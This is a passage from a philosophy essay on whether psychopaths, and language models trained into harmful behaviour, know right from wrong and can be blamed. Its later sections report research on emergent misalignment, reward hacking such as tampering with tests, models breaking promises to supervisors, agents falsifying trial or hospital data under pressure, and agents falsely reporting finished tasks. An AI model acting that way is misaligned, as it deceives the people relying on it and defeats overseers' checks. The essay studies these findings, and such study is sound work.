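Fairness also applies more clearly to what we do to people than to what we think of them. A reviewer can fairly call a novel dull even if its author could not have written a better one. If resentment is mainly a view of how someone has treated you, its accuracy matters most. Wallace's argument is stronger if resentment involves some willingness to see the wrongdoer suffer, as Strawson thought, because it is harder to justify being willing to see someone suffer for ignoring something he could not understand.

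### Blame as a message

Watson's 1987 essay treated blame as moral address, and "The Trouble with Psychopaths" applies the idea to people who can't understand what anyone is demanding of them. Macnamara calls this the argument from communication, which Stephen Darwall and David Shoemaker have also defended. In her version, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent is someone who is eligible for blame.
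2. Blame takes the form of resentment or indignation, which are addressed to the wrongdoer and seek a response from him.
3. Nobody is eligible to receive such a message unless he has the capacities he would need to respond to it.
4. The response that blame seeks is a sincere acknowledgement of fault, typically guilt followed by apology and amends.
5. This response requires moral competence.
6. So morally responsible agency requires moral competence.

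Macnamara's theory sets a higher standard than Wallace's, which doesn't require the capacity for guilt. Someone who fully understood why he shouldn't hurt people and could stop himself, but never felt guilty, would be responsible on Wallace's theory and exempt on Macnamara's.

Scanlon objects to the second step because people often keep their resentment to themselves, and it is hard to see how a private feeling could be a form of communication. Macnamara answers that a message is different from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is still in the garage. She thinks it is a message because it represents something and has the function of getting people to accept or act on what it represents. It has this function because earlier signs often had this effect, which is part of why people still make them. Similarly, hearts have the function of pumping blood because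 earlier hearts kept their owners alive by doing so.

Macnamara argues that resentment has a function of this kind. When a wrongdoer sees that someone resents him, he may feel guilty and make amends. This repairs relationships and helps hold the moral community together, and people who grow up in that community learn to care about morality and so to feel resentment themselves. Psychologists have found that fearful faces can make other people afraid, but Macnamara acknowledges that no comparable research shows that resentful faces produce guilt, and she relies on common experience instead.

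Even if Macnamara is right about this function, that may not show that resenting a psychopath is a mistake. A smoke alarm's function is to warn people, but it isn't faulty if it goes off during a fire in an empty house. Macnamara also thinks resentment functions to get other people to join in condemning the wrong. She compares it to an open letter, which is addressed to one person but meant for the public to read. Resentment of a psychopath can still perform this second function, and Smith could say that this is enough.

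Talbert objects that prisoners in Nazi concentration camps surely blamed their murderers, and that their blame had a point even though it failed to move the guards. Watson replies that people who won't respond to blame differ from people who can't. A Nazi or a member of the Mafia occasionally returns to morality because he cared about some people and some values all along, whereas a psychopath has no such concerns.

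Macnamara thinks this reply is incomplete, because Watson still has to explain why the difference matters to blame. She compares blaming a psychopath to promising a carrot to a donkey, an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. The promise goes wrong because a donkey isn't the kind of creature to which anyone can make a promise, not because the promise will have no effect. The guards could have felt guilty and didn't, so they performed their role badly, whereas a psychopath isn't qualified for the role.

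This answers Talbert's objection if a person must be able to feel guilt to qualify. Macnamara admits that she doesn't yet have a full theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, and Talbert would deny that blame has this requirement. The donkey is also an easier case than the psychopath. It would be bizarre to resent a donkey for kicking you, but many people don't find it bizarre to resent a psychopath who planned to hurt them and enjoyed it.

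### Do the two sides really disagree?

Talbert, Scanlon and Smith hold that psychopaths show contempt, while Wallace and Macnamara hold that it makes no sense to demand anything of them. Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability might seem to reconcile these claims. On his view, cruelty is attributable to psychopaths, but we can't hold them accountable for it, because they are incapable of the mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose.

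But Talbert and his allies reject this compromise because they think someone is accountable for any cruel act that is attributable to him. Nelkin rejects it because she thinks psychopaths are not even cruel. She does apply Watson's distinction to a slaveowner who has a general capacity for moral understanding but can't grasp the demands his slaves make of him. According to Ferzan's review, she thinks his wrongdoing is attributable to him although he isn't accountable for it. *Competence, Attributability, and Blame* goes further and denies that attributability is a kind of responsibility at all.

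Some of the disagreement is nevertheless about terminology. Talbert considers two accounts of the thought involved in resentment. On the first, the thought is that someone deliberately treated me in a way I didn't deserve, which can be true of a psychopath. The second adds that he could have recognised why he shouldn't, which can't be true of a psychopath. Talbert prefers the first account, but says that if it is wrong, we can still feel a very similar emotion toward psychopaths. Watson could accept much of this, because he also thinks we can regard psychopaths as cruel and not just dangerous.

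The remaining disagreement is about what we may do with that emotion. Nobody in this debate expects a psychopath to apologise sincerely, and everyone can agree that his victims may avoid him and warn others. But a victim who thinks he deserves to suffer for what he did needs more than the claim that he showed contempt, and Wallace's argument applies here. It seems reasonable to let her protest without first finding out what he could understand, but to require some evidence about this before anyone makes him suffer because he deserves it.

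### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Philosophers have argued on several grounds that psychopaths aren't responsible. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, mentions arguments that they lack moral understanding, moral rationality, personhood or full reactive attitudes. Whether any of these applies to real people depends on what psychologists have found.

Much of the discussion goes back to a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his subjects as psychiatric hospital patients whom the law classed as having psychopathic disorder. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients, using a test that psychologists had developed for children. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and Blame* that children as young as three think it is fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but that hitting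 someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. Unlike the convention against talking in class, the moral rule against hitting doesn't depend on anyone's authority.

Blair's psychopaths had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions, which he attributed to their lack of empathy. If another person's distress doesn't affect you, you may not see what makes hitting him different from breaking a school rule. Oddly, though, they tended to treat conventions as moral rules, saying that breaking either kind was wrong no matter who allowed it. Someone with no sense of morality might answer this way, but so might a patient who wanted to convince the staff that he had reformed.

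In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. Participants had to classify acts as moral or conventional wrongs, in a format that left less room for strategic answers. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of psychopathy did, as did unrelated factors such as IQ. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. This study deserves more weight than Blair's because it is larger and its method is better suited to people who have reasons to lie.

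Studies using other tests have mostly found small differences or none. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The published research may therefore exaggerate even this small effect.

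These results don't show that psychopaths have normal moral understanding, because the tests weren't designed to measure it. In one common test, people decide whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five people. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to push him as unusual, but many philosophers who understand morality well would push him too. In another test, people judge which reasons are most relevant to a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Most of the samples also consisted of students or other volunteers, and we may learn little about diagnosed psychopaths from their questionnaire scores.

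Other studies come closer to separating what people know from what they care about. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits differed from the rest in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. This supports Cima and colleagues, who found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders answered moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. However, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling for the victim. Among its community volunteers, psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing others distress.

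A person might also give the right answers because he knows what other people think. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which researchers asked some online participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

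Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the better question is whether psychopaths appreciate what is wrong with murder, and he tried to test this without relying on what they say. He and his collaborators gave prisoners a test of automatic reactions, like those psychologists use to study hidden racial bias. In prisoners low in psychopathy, words such as "murder" triggered a negative response in under a second. This response was much weaker or absent in prisoners high in psychopathy, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. He would have courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity and then confine them securely for treatment.

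This is probably the best evidence that something is missing in real psychopaths, since the reactions are hard to fake. But the comparison with racial bias suggests a difficulty. Someone may have a biased automatic reaction and still sincerely understand why racism is wrong, and we wouldn't usually excuse him for discriminating. If his reaction doesn't show that he can't appreciate the value of equality, then a psychopath's lack of an automatic reaction doesn't show that he can't appreciate what is wrong with murder. Russell might disagree, because he thinks a person with no moral feelings, like Jack, is less able to recognise moral considerations and act on them.

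Larsen argues that research offers little evidence for the popular belief that psychopaths profoundly lack moral judgement. In 2013, Brink doubted that the available evidence justified making psychopathy an excuse, and the later studies give little reason to change that conclusion. A court would still have to ask what a particular offender could understand, including in Harris's case, because his diagnosis of antisocial personality did not establish this.

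If many psychopaths know what is wrong but don't care, we also have to ask whether they are unable to care. Indifference to other people's suffering shouldn't be enough to excuse someone, because plenty of ordinary wrongdoers are indifferent too. Evidence from treatment might help show whether psychopaths can care. Sinnott-Armstrong says that Michael Caldwell's intensive behavioural programmes show some promise in reducing the harm psychopaths do. But a man can learn to behave better because it benefits him, so we would also need to know whether he behaves better when nobody can reward him.

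## What language models trained into bad behaviour still know about right and wrong

Researchers can train a copy of a well-behaved language model to behave badly, then ask both models the same questions. No such comparison is possible for Harris, so nobody can say how he would have turned out in a kinder home. Here, a model "knows" that an act is wrong if it reliably distinguishes wrong acts from permissible ones and can use the distinction in new situations. This thin sense of "know" doesn't require the model to have beliefs or experiences.

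Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The text includes novels, court reports and arguments about ethics, so the model learns a lot about how people talk about right and wrong before anyone tries to make it behave well. In fine-tuning, developers train it on a smaller set of examples showing the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader (often another program) scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. Every stage after pretraining is called post-training.

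### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears in a language model after training on a narrow bad task.

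*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that bad behaviour did not spread when Betley's team trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Giving flawed code to someone who trusts you is a betrayal, but giving it to a student who wants to study the flaws is not. The training seems to have spread bad behaviour only in the first case, which suggests the model already had some way of distinguishing the two. This is modest evidence of moral knowledge in the thin sense. A learned association between betraying people and other kinds of bad behaviour would be enough to explain it.

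Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

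Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers produced the same effect. The models in that experiment write out their reasoning before they answer, and some occasionally described themselves there as having a "bad boy" persona. A model that uses this label has connected its behaviour with a kind of character people disapprove of. But we would also expect the label from a model that had merely begun to imitate such characters.

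### Villains from the training text

To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. From 2.1 million components, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful training and artificially turned them up or down. They called one component with an especially strong effect the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the misaligned models.

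Their explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains. Villains give bad advice, so training on bad advice would make the model more likely to imitate a villain when answering other questions too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four other models. Amplifying a single component could make up to 62 per cent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these components, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Pretraining on better material may not prevent this. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning regardless of their pretraining text, even when it contained extra material about well-behaved AI.

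If this explanation is right, harmful training doesn't replace the model's understanding of morality with a new one. Readers recognise a villain in a novel by ordinary moral standards, and the model needs some understanding of those standards to imitate him consistently.

The change is easy to reverse, which supports this. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, and these came from one ambiguous case. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned. Neither set of examples was designed as ethics training, and if the harmful training had erased what the model had learned about right and wrong, 120 programming exercises could hardly have taught it again.

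This is the best evidence that harmful fine-tuning leaves the model's moral knowledge in place, though it doesn't show that the misaligned model was using that knowledge. The repair may also be less complete than it looks, since some of the bad behaviour remained on a wider set of tests after 180 steps of retraining. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

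*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) looked for moral knowledge inside a model more directly. It followed the internal directions that carry moral content through 25 stages of training in OLMo-3, a model whose developers release its intermediate versions. Very early in pretraining, these directions already had a similarity of 0.869 to their fully trained form, where 1 would be a perfect match, and by the end of pretraining the similarity was 0.999. Fine-tuning then rotated the directions together, lowering the similarity to 0.757, and later training left them there. The paper concludes that post-training reorients "moral comprehension" without teaching it again. But OLMo-3 had gone through ordinary post-training, so the result does not show what harmful training does. The word "comprehension" also overstates the finding, which is that an internal pattern tracks moral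 content.

### What the models report about themselves

Betley's team also trained models to behave in certain ways, such as making risky decisions, and the models could later describe the behaviour even though it had never been described to them. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked whether misaligned models would also describe themselves as harmful.

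Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out how bad each model could be, they had it answer each question about harm ten times and counted only the worst answer.

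| Training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models had averaged 0.07 for harmfulness. The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, which Vaugrante and colleagues take as evidence that models can recognise their own harmfulness. After retraining, however, the trivia models rated themselves as nearly harmless but could still give quite harmful answers.

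A model could also describe itself as harmful without having detected anything about itself. If training has strengthened a villainous persona, the model may call itself evil because that answer fits the persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) give this explanation for some of their results in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned separate versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each version a description of an aligned AI system and a description of a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned system as the one they resembled at least 96 per cent of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, picked the aligned system every time, even though the legal and security versions were among the most harmful of the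 six.

A misaligned model's description of its own character therefore mostly shows that the model can write fluently. The description can match or contradict the model's behaviour, depending on the subject of the training data.

In another test, Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own earlier answers next to an alternative, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on bad financial advice picked its own answer 99 per cent of the time when that answer was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when it was harmless and 14 per cent when it was very harmful. Neither model could have produced these results without some way of telling harmful answers from harmless ones, so that ability seems to have survived in both, even though they described themselves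 in opposite ways.

The results were less clear when the researchers asked the models to rate harm directly. The models rated harmful answers as less harmful than they were and harmless answers as more harmful. This might mean that harmful training had distorted their standards, but uncertainty alone tends to push ratings toward the middle of a scale, for both people and programs.

Vaugrante and colleagues also had their models complete a questionnaire on moral values by rating how well each of 36 statements described their opinion. After the models were trained on wrong trivia answers, their responses moved toward the opposite of the values the original models had expressed, and retraining moved them back. Harmful training can change the values a model says it holds as well as what it does. But the questionnaire doesn't test whether the model still knows which values other people would call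 right. JoJo and a torturer who knew that torture was wrong might give identical answers, as long as both were frank about what they liked.

### Cheating, permission and promises

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, a model might tamper with the tests meant to check its code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat this way made a model misbehave more widely. This effect was smaller when they told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable.

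This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it works by narrowing the gap between what the developers seem to intend and what the grader rewards, and adds that the protection is only partial. As with the educational code, the model learns the same conduct in both cases, but the conduct damages its character less when nobody has forbidden it.

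The model must therefore register whether an act is allowed, and this affects how it behaves in situations unrelated to the original task. This evidence is hard to dismiss as mere fluent speech, because nobody asked the model for a moral opinion. But it shows only limited knowledge. Gaming a coding test may be wrong only by convention, like talking in class, and we can't tell from the experiment whether permission would make the same difference to an act like hitting someone.

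Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether models that behave well are doing what their developers want or only what earns a high score. Ordinary tests can't show this, because the same behaviour usually does both. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

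The test used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's honesty depend more on what the grader rewarded. In a related experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences after training in reward hacking.

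The late version could evidently tell which action kept the promise, since it kept the promise almost every time when honesty paid, and it often spelled out the choice in its written reasoning. An inability to recognise a broken promise therefore can't explain its dishonesty. But its honesty was like the good behaviour of a psychopath who sees a policeman, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model treated the promise itself as a reason.

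### Acting against their own judgement

The closest thing to an admission comes from tests in which a model identifies an act as wrong before doing it. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models harmless business goals and then put them under pressure, for instance by having the company change direction. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) notes that some of the models identified an ethical violation in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. This looks like what Rosen called clear-eyed akrasia, and it is good evidence that the models had information about the wrongness of the act when they acted. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action neatly, so we can't assume that the models weighed the objection and overrode it.

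Other models find a justification before breaking a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models in 40 simulated jobs where they could hit a target only by breaking a rule. In one, a model had to recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial but found only 30. Another 25 were ineligible because their test results were 10.5 and the limit was 10.0. The model decided, without evidence, that these results might be data-entry errors, and replaced them with numbers that qualified. This is closer to the self-persuasion that Rosen considered hard to distinguish from akrasia.

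The rate of serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues then had each model judge the record of its own actions. The eleven models with violations each condemned between 61 and 96 per cent of their own, 247 of 298 in total. So ignorance of the relevant standards can't explain most of what they did. But each model made these judgements afterwards, with a scoring guide, so they don't show that it noticed the problem while it was working. People also find it easier to see what was wrong with a decision once the deadline has passed.

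Context made a large difference to whether the models used what they knew. Two of the jobs involved checking whether experimental results reached a statistical threshold. The models manipulated the data in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal.

Reblitz-Richardson avoided the hindsight problem by asking for the judgement and the action separately, in 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. If the average is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. Reblitz-Richardson asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, what Dana should do, and it consistently chose to report the true figure. When the model had to act as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

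In the scenarios that passed the study's checks, about one time in five the model did what it had judged to be wrong. It did so less often in versions of the stories without the pressure, so the pressure explains part of the gap between its judgements and its actions. Some of the rest may arise because the model could reason before judging but had to choose its action with a single letter, without reasoning first. When Reblitz-Richardson let it reason about the stakes before acting, its actions moved closer to its judgements.

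The gap also depended on post-training. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each built a model from the same pretrained version of Llama 3.1, but only Meta's showed the gap. Anything the two models learned about morality in pretraining was the same, so the difference in their conduct must come from post-training.

These were ordinary models under pressure, not models trained to be harmful. Their behaviour shows that a model can have moral knowledge and fail to act on it, so it is risky to infer ignorance from bad behaviour. It is equally risky to assume that a model knows a statement is false when it makes one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Without further evidence, we can't tell whether such an agent was knowingly misleading people or had lost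 track of what it had done.

### How researchers measure moral competence

Some AI researchers also use the term normative competence. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar applies it to reasons of every kind, not just moral ones. He separates the analytical part, knowing what the reasons support, from the practical part, being disposed to act accordingly. Most of his work so far concerns the analytical part.

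Most tests measure even less than that. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the models for a verdict, such as whether an act was right or wrong. Only about half asked for a justification, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Nearly all presented stories in which someone had already picked out the morally important facts. It is harder to notice that a colleague is being bullied than to judge the bullying after reading a paragraph about it.

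*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored five abilities separately: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them with reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing missing information. Judges who didn't know which answers came from people rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. The models did relatively worse when the researchers added irrelevant details to the stories. Lazar reports that a later test with 1,000 cases found almost no such weakness, but he says the test may have been too easy to reveal one.

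Scores are also hard to interpret without a human comparison. In a test called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for analysing each case, and the best models satisfied about 60 to 70 per cent of them. Lazar and Menghang Zhu then had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had, and the best score rose to 89 per cent. The models' moral reasoning had looked mediocre partly because they had been given a different task from the experts.

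A model can also match people's opinions without being able to apply a moral principle. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks. One is to predict the probability that people in a given population will give a particular judgement on a question. The other is to produce a judgement with a justification that follows from the principles of a moral theory and the relevant facts of the case. Success at either doesn't guarantee success at the other, a difficulty that also arises in testing psychopaths.

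### The facsimile problem

A language model has read far more moral argument than any psychopath, so a correct answer from it is even weaker evidence of understanding. Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that they distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). A model could perform well without being competent by imitating the surface of moral reasoning. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, reports that they wanted to slow down talk of moral expertise in AI until better tests exist.

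A model that has seen thousands of discussions of lying can write a sensible paragraph about a new lie by combining familiar phrases, without copying any discussion word for word. Its training data may also have included many published moral tests. Readers may see understanding where there is only copying, because they are used to fluent language coming from someone who understands it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia".

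A model can give a good answer for the wrong reason. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 concluded that it should follow the users' preferences because graders would reward that. Anyone who saw only its final choice would have thought it cared about the users.

One way to tell whether a model has values or only imitates them is to check whether its answers are consistent. Lazar and his collaborators wrote 100 series of seven statements, each a little more desirable than the last, and had models choose between these and unrelated alternatives. A model with settled values should choose the more desirable statements in a series more often. A model without post-training scored 10 per cent for coherence, and the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. The best models' choices are too orderly to be random imitation, but they are still fairly inconsistent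 for models that supposedly have values of their own.

The experiments on permission and retraining are less open than any questionnaire to the objection that the model only imitates moral competence, because the moral difference shows up in what the model later does. But they don't settle whether the model understands why the difference matters. It might only have learned which kinds of conduct go together in human writing, which would be knowledge from the outside, like Jill's knowledge of danger in Russell's example.

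A better test separates a rule from its purpose. Reblitz-Richardson created scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would harm someone who wasn't there, and let models reason before acting. Reasoning moved OLMo-3 and gpt-oss-20b toward obeying the procedure, although breaking it would have protected the person. Meta's Llama model moved much less, and toward contacting whoever was in charge. Lazar found something similar when users asked for help getting round unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often as they did for good rules, while Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing the two. He blames post-training and thinks the models can do better. A model that obeys a harmful rule may still be able to recognise the harm, but its knowledge of the rule is poor evidence that it recognises the harm.

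## Whether a model trained toward harmful goals could be excused as JoJo is

JoJo needs an exemption from blame only because he, unlike a landslide, is the kind of being who could otherwise deserve it. We therefore need to know whether a language model could be blameworthy before asking whether harmful training exempts it.

### Can a model be blameworthy at all?

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive round the man, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs him over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and the same information, does the same. Travis is plainly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber is literally ruthless too.

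Altehenger and colleagues rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's account of blame. On this account, someone is blameworthy if what he does is explained by an intrinsic desire for something bad, or by the lack of one for something good. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Travis has no such desire to avoid killing people. To show that Tesber lacks this desire in the same sense, Altehenger and colleagues first have to show that a machine can have desires at all. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you expect will bring it about. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory ties desire to learning. Louis, who is dancing with Ella, wants her to smile at him if seeing her smile makes him more likely to repeat whatever he has just done. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, so a taxi that learned by treating profit as success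 would want profit. The claim that a machine can have desires is more doubtful if desires require feelings.

The lack of a desire explains an act only if the desire could easily have been there. Crops fail because it didn't rain, not because aliens didn't make every living thing immortal, though that would also have saved the crops. Altehenger and colleagues think a toddler could not easily have had a desire to avoid killing people, so its absence doesn't explain what the toddler does. But an engineer could easily have given Tesber this desire. It seems odd to blame Tesber, and not the engineer, for its absence. An engineer could also have given a taxi better brakes, and nobody blames a taxi for its brakes. Altehenger and colleagues can answer that brakes have nothing to do with what a taxi wants, but then their case depends heavily on the claim that Tesber has desires at all.

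They are also concerned only with attributability. To blame Tesber in this sense is to judge it ruthless and disapprove of what it did, without resenting it or thinking it deserves punishment. This is close to what Mason calls objective blame. So even if they are right, it remains an open question whether anyone could fairly hold a model to account.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models are the kind of agent that can be responsible, because a responsible agent must be able to commit herself to something, as a person does when she makes a promise and later recognises that she has kept or broken it. Her thoughts must therefore mean something to her. If she thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, and its reading is about the temperature only because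 people interpret it that way. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's output. The model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is and picks one, often partly at random, and neither the calculation nor the randomness commits it to anything. It may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two.

If Keshet is right, how a model was trained makes no difference to whether it can be blamed. Any model, harmful or harmless, would be beyond blame for the same reason a thermometer is. Responsibility would stay with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the model.

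Keshet's account of training fits pretraining better than the training that follows it. Keshet writes that models don't sample their own outputs during training, but in reinforcement learning they do, and the grader's scores change what they produce later. This makes it harder to infer what models can't do from how developers build them, though it doesn't prove that a model can commit itself to anything. Keshet also accepts that a physical system could have thoughts that mean something to it, as the brain apparently does, and so has to say what a model lacks. The most plausible answer is contact with the world, since a model that learns only from text connects words only with other words. Keshet thinks models that also process images or sound still rely mostly on text.

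The two sides mainly disagree about whether a state counts as a desire just because it plays the right role. Altehenger and colleagues think it probably does, while Keshet thinks a state can play that role without meaning anything to the system that has it. Philosophers of mind have argued about this for decades, and examples about blame are unlikely to settle it. But if Altehenger and colleagues are right, it makes sense to ask whether a model could be excused because of its training.

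A model might also escape blame because it lacks normative competence. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) discuss this ability as part of John Rawls's account of what makes someone a person for political purposes. Rawls required the capacity for a sense of justice, which they treat as a general ability to judge and act in the light of moral norms. They think leading models already show "considerable normative competence". These models can explain the main moral theories, identify what matters morally in an unfamiliar case, and follow long documents about how they should behave. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any current system has everything Rawls required, because a person must act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them.

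They don't think this difference is a matter of feeling. Rawls worried about citizens who respect other people's rights only while it suits them, and would stop if they became powerful enough. On this reading, an agent acts from a principle if it would reliably keep to it even when it would gain by breaking it. Researchers can test whether a model does this, for instance by putting it in the majority in one vote and the minority in another. The late version of OpenAI's o3 would probably fail, since whether it kept its promise depended largely on what its grader rewarded.

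### Does being designed excuse a machine?

Even if a model can be blameworthy, it didn't choose its training. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that this excuses almost any machine. Many philosophers consider companies morally responsible in their own right because companies have goals, ways of making decisions and policies about harm. An intelligent machine can have all of these too, but Courtenage thinks it lacks the control over its choices that a company has.

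Suppose someone secretly limits your options so that you must harm one of two people. You may still be responsible for the harm you choose to do, if you really want to do it. But if they secretly implant the beliefs and desires from which you choose, Courtenage thinks you aren't responsible, even though you do exactly what you want. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. Courtenage thinks every machine is in this position, because its designers give it a goal and a way of pursuing it, and couldn't rely on it otherwise. A company isn't in this position, because its members bring in their own values and can change its policies.

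Courtenage doesn't think making the machine's choices partly random would help, because the designers would have put the randomness there too. Letting the machine rewrite its own program wouldn't help either, since it would judge every change by the values it already had. JoJo is in a similar position, but Wolf exempts him because his values keep him from seeing what is wrong with them, not because they came from someone else.

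Courtenage allows one exception, which is that a robot's design might not excuse what it does if the design is weak, as when designers tell it only to make people happy and leave it to find out how. It is hard to say whether a language model's design is weak in this sense. The only objective in pretraining is to predict text, and nobody writes out a model's values line by line. But a criminal who fine-tunes a model to cheat pensioners has a definite purpose, and if he succeeds, the model serves it. Such fine-tuning is closer to covert manipulation than most upbringings are.

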